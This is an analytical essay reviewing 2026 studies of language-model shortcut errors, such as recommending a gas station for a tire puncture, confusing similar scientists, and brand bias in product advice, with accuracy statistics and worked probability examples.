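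A better sweep would make the station sound more car-related without making repairs more likely, for example by naming it after a racing driver or placing it next to a motor museum. If a model then became more likely to recommend the gas station for a puncture, trust in the description would be a much less convincing explanation.

In another of their sweeps, which used a scope constraint, someone needs a certified document and can go to a copy shop or the courthouse. The copy shop's price advantage ranges from nothing to $500. Five of the six models preferred the courthouse at every price difference, so these models can keep to a scope constraint when the competing cue is money. However, a model could also get this right by association alone, because "certified" and "courthouse" are closely associated.

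### Why 59% became 84%

The sweep covers only one scenario. On the 40 semantic-match prompts, which cover more, the first version of the paper reported an average accuracy of 59.0%, with individual models ranging from 46.7% to 80.0%. This was the lowest average of the four cue families, just below proximity (59.1%), with efficiency at 61.4% and cost at 68.1%. The revised version reports 83.9% for scope constraints, so the two versions give quite different impressions of how often models go wrong.

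The main difference is in the scoring. The 59.0% is *strict* accuracy, which counts a prompt as correct only if all ten answers to it are correct. The 83.9% is *trial* accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers a prompt correctly nine times out of ten, that prompt counts as 0 in strict accuracy and 0.9 in trial accuracy.

Strict accuracy therefore says little about how often a single answer is wrong. If models fail 41% of the prompts under the strict rule, they may have failed every one of those prompts all ten times, which would put trial accuracy at 59.0%. Or they may have slipped just once on each:

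$$0.590 + 0.410 \times 0.9 = 0.959$$

Anything from 59.0% to 95.9% of the answers could be correct. But trial accuracy doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If a model had an independent 83.9% chance of answering correctly each time, it would get all ten answers right on only about 17% of the prompts (0.839^10). The strict scores are much higher, so the errors must cluster on certain prompts.

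The choice of measure can change which of two models ranks higher. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strict accuracy of 66.8% and GPT-OSS-20B 51.0%, but GPT-OSS-20B had the higher trial accuracy, at 79.1% against 77.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to be right every time or wrong repeatedly, while GPT-OSS-20B more often gave a mix of right and wrong answers to the same question. Trial accuracy is more useful to someone who asks once, and strict accuracy to a company that wants to know how many questions its assistant can be relied on to answer correctly.

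Ambiguous verdicts also lower the strict score. *Code, data, and citation*, the project's page for rerunning the benchmark, lists three possible verdicts: correct, incorrect and ambiguous. Since all ten answers must be correct, one sensibly hedged reply ("call them first") could fail the whole prompt if the judge finds it ambiguous.

The two figures also cover different prompts. The 59.0% is for prompts with a fitting name, while the 83.9% is for scope constraints under any cue, and only 40 of the 130 scope prompts on the website use a fitting name. The difference in scoring matters more. The first version gave a strict accuracy of 62.6% for scope constraints, only 3.6 points above the figure for fitting names. With so few prompts, several of them versions of the same scenario, that gap is poor evidence that names mislead models more than distance or price does.

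Not all the errors are recommendations of the wrong business, either. The lowest and highest strict scores for scope constraints, 46.2% and 77.7%, match 60 and 101 prompts out of 130, so they seem to include the prompts with the constraint removed. Telling a driver who needs fuel to avoid the gas station would then lower the score, as would sending a driver with a puncture there. In the first version, 12 of the 14 models did worse when the constraint was removed, although the judge was also least reliable on those prompts.

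### A smaller set with agreed answers

Li and colleagues built a second collection, CORE-100, that avoids many of these problems. Each of its 100 scenarios is written as a paired test, with two more versions that add a sentence to test the effect of hints. Every prompt asks for a choice between two actions, so a simple program can read the answer without a model as judge.

Twenty-two trained annotators answered the questions themselves, and only scenarios with broad agreement were kept. Of the first 100 candidates, 54 passed all the checks. The other 46 were replaced with revised and new scenarios over two more rounds. A language model, Claude, drafted and repaired the texts, which might have favored the two Claude models in the test, but neither ranked first.

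In July 2026, ten models answered each prompt seven times. The formula for selectivity is the one used for the car wash, $S = p_A - p_R$. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model, the paper gives an accuracy of 0.916 when the constraint applies and 0.694 when it doesn't. The first of these is $p_A$. The second is the share of answers that correctly dropped the constraint, so $p_R$ is what remains:

$$p_R = 1 - 0.694 = 0.306$$

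$$S = 0.916 - 0.306 = 0.610$$

In about 8% of its answers, GPT-5.4 missed a constraint that applied, and in about 31% it acted on one that didn't. Its most frequent answers show the same imbalance. Across the 100 scenarios, it switched correctly between the two versions in 63, chose the constraint-respecting action both times in 29, and chose the tempting option both times in 8.

The other models vary a good deal, and so does the balance between the two kinds of error:

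| Model | $p_A$, all scenarios | $p_A$, scope only | $p_R$, all scenarios | $S$, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 1.00 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 1.00 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.97 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 1.00 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
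| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.99 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.99 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 1.00 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 1.00 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher $p_A$ than Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but its selectivity is lower than either's because it more often respects constraints that aren't there. The human raters had a $p_A$ of 0.965 and a $p_R$ of 0.098, for a selectivity of 0.867. These figures are biased in the raters' favor, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to pick the scenarios.

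Across the ten models, 99.6% of answers to the 24 scope scenarios respected the constraint when it applied. There were roughly seven misses in about 1,680 answers, most of them from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model overall, missed none. All of GPT-5.4's misses were on presence constraints, such as the one in the car wash scenario.

When the scope constraint didn't apply, models still acted as if it did in 21.4% of their answers. In the tire example, this would be like sending a driver to a garage when they only want fuel. The estimate is very uncertain (95% interval: 10% to 34%) because it rests on 24 scenarios, and the breakdown by constraint was exploratory, not one of the planned main tests. The other four families had rates between 18.8% and 28.0%, so the error isn't specific to scope.

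Taken at face value, these results are nearly the opposite of the worry about gas stations. On questions with agreed answers, models almost never picked a business that couldn't provide the service, but they quite often passed over one that could.

I am less ready to conclude that models check what a business offers. A forced choice names the right business, so a model can pick it by association alone, as with the mechanic in the tire question. The same association can also cause over-activation. If a model picks a tire shop for a puncture only because of the word "tire", it will also pick the tire shop for a driver who just wants air in a soft tire. Association shortcuts could therefore explain some of the 21.4% too. HOB's open question is harder because it mentions only the gas station, so the model has to supply the tire shop itself.

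The 24 scenarios also share a constraint, but they may not share a cue. In some, the wrong business may be appealing because of its price or distance, so the 99.6% doesn't measure the effect of fitting names alone.

### When a category is good evidence

The flat-tire question, the best-known example of the shortcut, may not have an agreed answer. When Li and colleagues selected scenarios for CORE-100, they excluded candidates whose constraint turned out to be "probabilistic or contestable". The list of excluded scenarios includes the identifier D4-001, which belongs to the flat-tire question in HOB. If the identifier refers to the same question in both places, the question failed CORE-100's test of having an agreed answer.

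The dropped scenarios about watch batteries and pool bleach themselves relied on overly narrow ideas of what a category is for, namely that a jewelry store only sells jewelry and that household bleach is only for laundry. Those ideas produced the supposed hidden constraints, and the tempting answers were sound. A model that over-activates on a scope question may be making the same mistake.

Inferring that a business provides a service from its category is reasonable when enough businesses in that category provide it. The strength of an association is an unreliable guide to that proportion. Gas stations are closely associated with cars, but the share that patch tires may be small. A jewelry store is a good place to try for a battery, even though jewelry stores have little to do with batteries in general.

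What the driver says should then change the estimate. Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that 15% of gas stations repair tires. Suppose also that customers would say "handles all sorts of car stuff" about 60% of the stations that do and 10% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this station repairs tires is

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.15}{0.60 \times 0.15 + 0.10 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.090}{0.175} \approx 0.51$$

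One vague remark has raised the station's probability from low to about 50%. If the two rates are 50% and 2% for the stronger claim that the station handles everything automotive, the probability is 0.82.

Whether to go also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that the tire has only a slow leak, so the car can still be driven, and that the station is 5 minutes away. The mechanic is 30 minutes away, from home or from the station, and a phone call to the station takes 2 minutes. The expected travel time, including any call, is as follows:

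| What the driver says | Chance of a repair | Straight to the mechanic | Gas station first | Call the station first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a gas station nearby | 0.15 | 30.0 min | 30.5 min | 28.3 min |
| It handles all sorts of car stuff | 0.51 | 30.0 min | 19.6 min | 19.1 min |
| It handles everything automotive | 0.82 | 30.0 min | 10.5 min | 11.6 min |

Going to the gas station first is better than going to the mechanic first whenever the chance of a repair there exceeds 5/30, or about 17%. A station that probably doesn't repair tires can therefore still be worth trying if it is close enough. If the tire is completely flat, the chance must be much higher to justify the stop, because every extra minute of driving does damage.

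HOB counts "no" as the right answer in all three rows. Under these invented numbers, a careful adviser would change the answer from row to row and suggest a phone call in the top two. The adviser would also favor the gas station more as its description improved, as most of the six models did in the name sweep.

This adviser's answer would depend more on the *service* than the answer of a model taking the shortcut. Given the same description of the same station, the adviser's estimate should be near certainty for fuel, fairly high for air, low for a puncture repair and very low for a new gearbox. A model that uses the topic alone would probably distinguish much less between these four requests, since all of them are about cars.

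## Does the model lack the fact or fail to use it?

A careful adviser needs at least a rough idea of how many gas stations repair tires. When a model recommends the wrong business, asking it for that estimate in a separate conversation can help show whether it lacked the information or failed to use it.

Hu and colleagues do this in TrapQA, a set of questions released in 2026, with one part on everyday errands and another on scientists. Most of the evidence on this point comes from the scientist part, because only that part has separate questions about the underlying facts. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, with web search and other tools switched off.

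### Errands built from word associations

The errand part, Real-Life Constrained QA, starts from Small World of Words (SWOW), a database of the first words people think of in response to over 12,000 English cue words. Hu and colleagues took the most common first responses as candidate shortcuts. They merged duplicates, dropped responses that are very common or very rare in English, and sorted the rest into eight templates, each with its own kind of constraint. For example, one template requires bringing a vehicle, and another involves a physical item with no digital substitute. GPT then wrote short scenarios with two options, Claude checked them for ambiguity, and Hu and colleagues removed weak ones by hand, leaving 500.

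In one question, a utility trailer's clearance tag is ready, and a tester is waiting at the pad to pull the trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery. The options are to tow the trailer there or walk. The tester needs the trailer, but a model chose walking, perhaps because a finished tag sounds like something to collect on foot. In another question, someone reporting a toll error can give payroll either the original receipt or a copy. Payroll only scans receipts, while the toll agency wants the original before it gives a refund. The right choice is to give payroll the copy, but a model chose the original.

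Claude made 81 errors (16.2%), GPT 44 (8.8%), Gemini 18 (3.6%) and the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 182 (36.4%). At least one model was wrong on each of 211 questions (42.2%). If the four models' errors were independent, this share would be about 53%, so the models tend somewhat to fail on the same questions.

Unlike the tire question, these prompts contain the information that decides the answer. The trailer prompt describes what the tester is going to do. A missing fact therefore probably doesn't explain the error, although a model might not have learned that a breakaway switch is attached to the trailer.

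The results are weaker evidence about associations. Hu and colleagues break the errors down by type of scenario, but not by how strongly people associated the original words. It is unclear how much of any SWOW association is left in the trailer question after the templates, rewriting and filtering. None of the ten constraint types they list is about whether a business offers a service, and more than half of the questions require an object to be present. They also don't report selectivity, so some of the right answers could come from models always choosing to bring the object.

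### Two similar scientists

Scientist QA has 2,925 questions, each about a pair of easily confused scientists. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names, and used embeddings to find the most similar pairs. They lowered the similarity scores of short profiles, since two profiles can look alike just because they contain little information. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them.

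One test item describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model chooses between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the correct answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also answers two *probe* questions, whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. If it answers both correctly and still chooses Einstein, it can produce the deciding facts but did not apply them.

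| Model | Thinking | Wrong answers | Both probes right | Wrong when both probes right | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
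| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Gemini has the highest share of errors with both probes right (last column), but it answered both probes correctly on nearly every question, so most of its few errors had to fall there. The column before it is more informative. Having both facts helped Claude with low thinking, but it still chose the wrong scientist on 19.0% of the questions for which it had them, compared with 39.7% of the rest.

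A model can answer a yes-or-no probe correctly by guessing, so some of the "both right" cases are luck. A model guessing by coin flip would get both probes wrong as often as both right. Claude with low thinking got both wrong on only 25 questions, so coin-flip guessing accounts for roughly 25 of the 2,233 questions where it got both right. That is too few to explain most of the 424 errors in that group.

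A more serious problem is that the probes test only the deciding fact. A model might know the facts about the Nobel Prize but not that Witten gave the Gibbs Lecture. It would then have a reason to reject each candidate, and choosing Einstein would be partly due to ignorance. Some errors that look like a failure to use knowledge may therefore come from missing knowledge about the rest of the description.

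A right answer doesn't always mean the model knows the deciding facts, since with two options it can often choose the right scientist without them. With thinking off, only 62% of DeepSeek's right answers were on questions where it also got both probes right.

### Supplying the profiles, or more time to think

Hu and colleagues repeated every question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight settings produced no errors. Claude with low thinking went from 699 errors to 5, and DeepSeek with thinking off went from 1,089 to 99. The models could evidently handle the word "never" and compare two people when the prompt contained the facts, so the names-only errors came from failing to recall the facts or failing to use them. The profiles supply every fact in the description, not just the deciding one, so this result doesn't show whether the models lacked a fact or failed to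 use it.

More thinking reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but GPT's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models'.

Thinking could help a model recall more facts or use them better, and Claude's results suggest it does both. With thinking, the share of questions on which Claude got both probes right rose by ten percentage points. Its errors on questions where it got both probes right fell from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell from 275 to 116. The larger drop was on questions where the deciding facts were already available, as we would expect if thinking helped Claude use what it knows.

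Hu and colleagues also wrote 1,500 questions of the same kind about athletes, musicians and buildings. GPT-5.2 answered 88.6% correctly, close to its score on scientists, so the difficulty isn't limited to scientific biographies.

### A mathematical model of the shortcut

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a *latent key-task model*. A *key* is a feature of the prompt that indicates a kind of problem, called a *task*. "Latent" means that neither is directly observable. In the car wash question, the key "50 meters" indicates the task of choosing transport by distance, and the key "car wash" indicates the task of getting the car there.

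Each combination of a key *k* and a task *t* is a path to an answer. For a prompt *z*, the probability of an answer *y* is an average over all paths, weighted by how much the model relies on each one:

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\,P(y \mid z;k,t)$$

The weights start from frequencies in the training text. The prior weight of a path, $\pi(k,t)$, is the relative frequency of the key multiplied by how often that task accompanies it. Hu and colleagues then consider just two paths, a shortcut path (marked *s*) and a correct path (marked with a star). Their *shortcut dominance theorem* says that, under certain assumptions,

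$$\text{odds of the shortcut answer} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} \times \frac{r_s}{r_*} \gtrsim 1$$

The odds are those of the shortcut answer over the correct one, and the sign ≳ means "at least roughly". The first fraction compares the two paths' prior weights, and the second compares *r*, the probability that each path leads to its own answer. Here is the car wash question with invented numbers:

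| | Shortcut path | Correct path |
|---|---|---|
| Key | "50 meters" | "car wash" |
| Task | Choose transport by distance | Get the car to the car wash |
| Relative frequency of the key | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Frequency of the task given the key | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Prior weight (product of the two) | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Chance that the path gives its own answer | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The prior weights favor the shortcut by 6 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.95/0.90 gives about 6.3 to 1, so the model outputs "walk" 86% of the time. The decision score is the natural logarithm of 6.3, about 1.8.

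The theorem shows how a model could have all the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. The correct path exists and usually leads to "drive", but it has too little weight to determine the answer.

The proof has a gap, however, because it leaves out a factor that corrects for how often each key comes with tasks other than the two being compared. It does so on the grounds that this factor is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt. But a bounded factor can still reverse the result, so frequency can favor a shortcut without guaranteeing that it dominates. Suppose the shortcut key is 1.1 times as common as the correct key and its text is split evenly between the two tasks. The correct key comes with the correct task 10% of the time, never with the shortcut task, and otherwise with tasks that this prompt rules out. The theorem's formula gives the shortcut path 5.5 times the weight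 of the correct path (1.1 × 0.5/0.1). But once the prompt has ruled out the other tasks, the correct key always leads to the correct task, so the ratio is only 0.55 (1.1 × 0.5/1) and the correct path has more weight.

### Does the prompt change the balance?

The theorem also assumes that, once the prompt has brought up the two keys, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. If this were generally true, extra information would be useless. The scientist questions are a counterexample, because adding profiles removed almost all the errors without changing the two names or the description.

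CORE-100, the set of paired everyday choices, allows a cleaner test. Li and colleagues added one of two clauses to the version in which the constraint applies. One clause states the prerequisite without giving the answer, such as that a couch is far too heavy to carry. The other is irrelevant but equally long and in the same position, such as that the couch has a light gray cover. Comparing the two separates the effect of the information from the effect of adding words. (HOB's own "explicit" prompts can't do this, because some also change the question. One asks how to get the car to the car wash.)

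The figures below are the share of answers that respected the constraint:

| Model | No added clause | Irrelevant clause | Prerequisite stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.967 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.984 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.904 | 0.970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.950 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

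The irrelevant clause made almost no difference, while the prerequisite removed most of the top three models' errors. The content of the prompt can therefore change how a model weighs two options.

These models had presumably learned that couches are heavy, so the clause probably worked as a reminder. But Li and colleagues didn't test separately whether the models knew the facts, so some clauses may have given some models new information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, since including the prerequisite in the prompt lowered its error rate only from 6% to 5%. The contrast is weak evidence about the tire question, because models already respected nearly all of CORE-100's scope constraints without help.

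A model can also state the constraint but fail to use it and give the wrong answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 20 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the car wash question under one long set of instructions. Seven answers identified the constraint, but only two of those seven recommended driving, which is the correct answer. Four others recommended driving without identifying the constraint. The sample is tiny, and the scoring relied on matching phrases.

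Hu and colleagues expect their assumption to hold when the two keys seldom appear together in training text, because the model has then had little chance to learn which matters more when both are present. Gas stations, mechanics and tires often appear together, so the tire question may lie outside the theorem's main case.

They also offer a weaker version in which the prompt can multiply or divide each path's weight by up to a factor *B*. The shortcut paths are then sure to have more weight if their prior advantage exceeds $B^2$. In the car wash example, where the advantage is 6 to 1, the shortcut paths still have more weight if *B* is 2 ($B^2$ = 4), but the prompt could reverse this if *B* is 2.5 ($B^2$ = 6.25). This version is more believable, but it can't be used to predict much until someone measures *B*. Nobody has measured the training frequencies for these questions either, and Hu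 and colleagues say their results don't establish frequency as the only cause of the errors.

### Fame had the opposite effect

If frequency in training text drives the errors, models probably pick famous scientists more often, since more text mentions them. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by averaging the length, page views and number of external links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions.

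All eight settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous. Claude with low thinking was wrong on 17.4% of these questions and 34.2% of the others. GPT with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% and 13.5%, respectively. Even when a model got exactly one probe right, so that its own answers didn't settle the question, it chose the more famous scientist no more than half the time.

A simple frequency account doesn't easily explain this. Hu and colleagues reply that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role, not a general preference for famous names. That is possible, and it fits the distinction between a key and a task, but they didn't count how often each person and relation appeared together, so the explanation is hard to test.

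Fame may make a wrong answer both more tempting and easier to reject, because it probably also makes facts easier to recall. A model is more likely to have learned that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, which rules him out, than to have learned the same fact about an obscure physicist. The probes give this some support. When a model got only one probe right, it made more errors if it had missed the fact about the wrong scientist (46.0% for GPT with high thinking) than if it had missed the one about the right scientist (31.8%). The difference was in the same direction in all eight settings.

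The same could be true of businesses. Training on a lot of text about gas stations might strengthen a model's association between them and cars, but it might also teach the model what gas stations don't do.

### Which river is longer?

Fame did mislead models in a different kind of comparison. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on questions such as which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities has more people. It also asked for each number separately, such as the length of each river. The models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and were small by current standards, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

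Comparing the two numbers a model gave would have produced the right answer considerably more often than asking the model to choose directly. Larger models chose better, but not always because their numbers were more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models and still made worse choices. Lehmann and colleagues may have somewhat overestimated the gap between the two methods, because when a reply contained several numbers, they kept the one closest to the truth.

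Lehmann and colleagues next tested which cues influenced the model's choices. Popular cities are often bigger, so a model that chooses the more popular city could be using popularity as a shortcut or using what it knows about size. To separate the two, they selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. They then divided the model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect.

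The order of the two names had the largest effect of the three cues, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. For popularity, the ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25. The third cue was whether a name's word vector was closer to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest". This cue is the closest of the three to a word-level association, and it had the smallest effect, with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. A model that fails to use a fact may therefore just be choosing whichever option came first, rather than following an association.

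For the smallest models, a simple formula using only these three cues predicted the choice better than the model's own numbers. The larger models' choices tended to match their numbers when the two numbers were far apart or accurate, and to match the cues when the numbers were unreliable. This is a fairly sensible use of a shortcut, because choosing the better-known city is a reasonable guess when a model can estimate two cities' populations only roughly.

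Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points on average. But when Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning, in many cases the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. So the written numbers don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer.

### Can hidden states reveal the error?

All these experiments compare a model's answers with each other. If a model has a fact but doesn't use it, its hidden states might contain a sign of the conflict. Hu and colleagues tried several existing error detectors on answers to Scientist QA from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

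They measured each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

| What the detectors use | All questions | Questions with both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (three detectors) | 0.569–0.657 | 0.573–0.730 |
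| Signs of uncertainty (three detectors) | 0.528–0.580 | 0.518–0.593 |
| Both scientists' full profiles (one detector) | 0.987 | 0.926 |

On the full set, the best detector based on hidden states ranked a wrong answer above a right one only about two times in three. Uncertainty was even less useful, because wrong answers were often given with high confidence. The larger models' stated confidence was also unreliable. With thinking off, DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 84.9 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers.

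The detector with the profiles did far better, but it was given the facts, so the results aren't directly comparable. Its performance does show that the errors are easy to catch with reliable evidence from outside the model.

The hidden states may contain the neglected fact despite the weak results. These detectors look for general signs of error, so they could miss a fact about one scientist's Nobel Prize. The model might also have the fact in its weights but not retrieve it while answering, which would leave no conflict in the hidden states to detect. A high AUROC wouldn't show that the model had used the fact either, because a detector can learn from information that doesn't affect the answer. To settle the question, researchers would have to look for that fact in the hidden states and then alter it to see whether the answer changes.

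## Do such associations also steer product and provider recommendations?

The questions about car washes, tires and scientists each have an answer that the researchers counted as correct. When people ask for advice, such as which family car to buy or which online service to use, several answers would often do, which makes a shortcut harder to detect. If a model recommends a famous moisturizer, it may have favored a familiar name, relied on an association between the brand and skin care, or picked a product that suits the person asking.

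These explanations imply different results when the request changes. A preference for familiar names should help a famous brand whatever the shopper needs. A category-level association should help it with every request on its topic, including those its products can't meet. If the model chooses by suitability, it should recommend the brand for only some requests on that topic.

Two comparisons can separate them. Researchers can change only the name and keep the need and product description fixed, so any change in the answer comes from the name. They can then keep the names fixed and change the need within the same topic, as in a paired test. For the tire question, the first comparison would list a business's services in full and call it a gas station in one prompt and a garage in the other. The gas station name sweep didn't isolate the name, because its descriptions also changed which services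 were likely.

### Changing the name

The first comparison in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) used skin-care products. Each prompt listed ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

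Chu and Hou then varied which brand had the better specifications:

| Real brand's specifications | Invented brand's specifications | Real brand chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 96.6% |
| Good | Bad | 95.8% |
| Bad | Good | 3.0% |
| Bad | Bad | 96.7% |

The brand name decided the choice when the specifications were equal and hardly mattered when the invented brand was clearly better. Chu and Hou call it a tiebreaker. This general preference for familiar names is a reasonable default, because a shopper facing ten identical descriptions has some reason to choose the brand with a track record.

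The models differed more when the invented brand was only slightly better. When its rating was a tenth of a star higher, the smallest advantage Chu and Hou tested, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. Claude's choice is hard to call a mistake, since such a small difference is a weak reason to trust an unknown brand.

The experiment also used the same shopper throughout, and nearly every shopper wants a high rating and a low price. Chu and Hou did not test whether a model would recommend CeraVe to someone who needs a product that CeraVe doesn't make, which would be an error like the gas station one.

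### Changing the need

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on needs. They collected requests posted on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The main set has 800 requests about cars, 800 about laptops and 226 about headphones, and some experiments add several thousand about software and computer hardware. The seven models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and five open-weight models with 8 to 80 billion parameters.

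One experiment kept the car names fixed and varied the shopper's request. For each of 94 car requests, it paired a car that a Reddit user had mentioned in reply with another car of the same broad type. The two cars appeared about equally often in the Reddit data, so popularity was little help in choosing between them. Four models saw each pair with its own request, with a different shopper's request, or with no request. The models could choose a car or answer that the two were equal, that neither was suitable, or that they had too little information.

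Without a request, no model chose a car. With another shopper's request, the models rejected both cars in 57% to 72% of their answers, compared with 9% to 16% with the right request. The models were evidently using more than the topic, because every request was about cars and the topic alone would have given them no reason to reject both.

The models chose the Reddit user's car 23 to 31 percentage points more often with that user's own request than with another shopper's. Almost all of this gain came from cases where the models had chosen neither car with the other shopper's request. Switches from one car to the other added at most 4.3 points. The models could identify when a pair was the wrong sort of car, but the experiment doesn't show that they could identify which of two similar cars fit better.

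### When advice breaks a requirement

Hallak and colleagues also checked ordinary written advice against facts about the cars. For 149 requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission, such as all-wheel drive, they compared the seven models' 3,129 answers with government records and manufacturers' specifications. In 34 answers, the recommended car clearly lacked the requested feature. Mistral-14B gave 17 of these answers, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus gave none.

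The 34 conflicts are 1.1% of all answers, but the true share may be higher. Hallak and colleagues confirmed that the car met the requirement in only 356 answers and couldn't settle most of the rest, often because they couldn't tell which version of the car the answer referred to. A similar check of 924 answers about wired and wireless headphones found no conflicts and left 129 unsettled.

In the 34 cases, the advice overrode a stated need, but it is unknown whether an association was responsible. A model might recommend a car because people associate that car with snow, or because its information about the car's drivetrain is wrong.

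In a separate test, Hallak and colleagues gave models search phrases from Amazon shoppers, each with four shortened product titles, one that Amazon's dataset labels an exact match and three that it labels irrelevant. Claude Opus missed the exact match on 26.4% of the searches, GPT-5.4 on 29.8% and Llama-8B on 41.4%. These figures may overstate the models' errors because some labels are wrong. For the search "helen butler", the supposed exact match is a license-plate lamp. The shortened titles may also have lacked useful details.

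All this is only loosely relevant to recommendations of unsuitable services. These shoppers had usually settled on a kind of product, so most brands a model could name sell something of the right kind. The driver with a puncture, however, has to choose between kinds of business, one of which may not do the job.

### Global brands, local brands and countries

An older study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), found something closer to a category-level association, with models tending to match global brands such as Nike with positive words and local brands with negative ones. The study tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models on sentences about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. The models filled a blank with a positive, negative or neutral word, or chose a brand to go with such a word. The association was weak in some models and moderate in others,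 with Kendall's tau correlations of 0.04 to 0.49, where 0 means no association.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues then replaced the brand names with just "global brand" or "local brand". The correlation was higher without names in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. When GPT-4o filled in the describing word, the correlation rose from 0.143 to 0.394. The models therefore linked the category itself with praise, regardless of what they had learned about particular companies. But the test sentences don't describe anyone's needs, so they can't show whether the association would override a person's needs.

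In a second experiment, a user wants gifts for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor country, and can give both the same type of brand. The models suggested a luxury brand for the friend in the rich country in 88% to 100% of their answers, and a non-luxury brand for the other friend in 84% to 98%. The prompt doesn't include either friend's taste, so the models apparently used the country's wealth instead. The prompt may also have encouraged this by contrasting the two countries.

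When the prompt named the shopper's country and a global and a local brand cost the same, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B chose the local brand in 75% to 85% of their answers, reversing the general preference for global brands. Gemma-7B chose the local brand in only 23%. GPT-4o chose local shoes 99% of the time and global electronics 98%, which is a fairly reasonable default because more countries have well-known shoemakers than electronics makers.

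A model's origin matters too. *Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Chinese and international models on 1,909 questions. The Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands in 96.8% of the relevant answers, and the international models did so in 31.2%. The gap was much smaller for Western brands, at 81.3% and 72.1%. The questions were all in English, so their language can't explain the difference between the groups. Each group probably favors names that were common in its training text.

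The language of a question can also change a single model's recommendations. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that global suppliers dominated a search assistant's answers in English, but the assistant named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. This is a sensible default for most people who ask in that language, although it could mislead someone buying from abroad.

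### Providers in generated code

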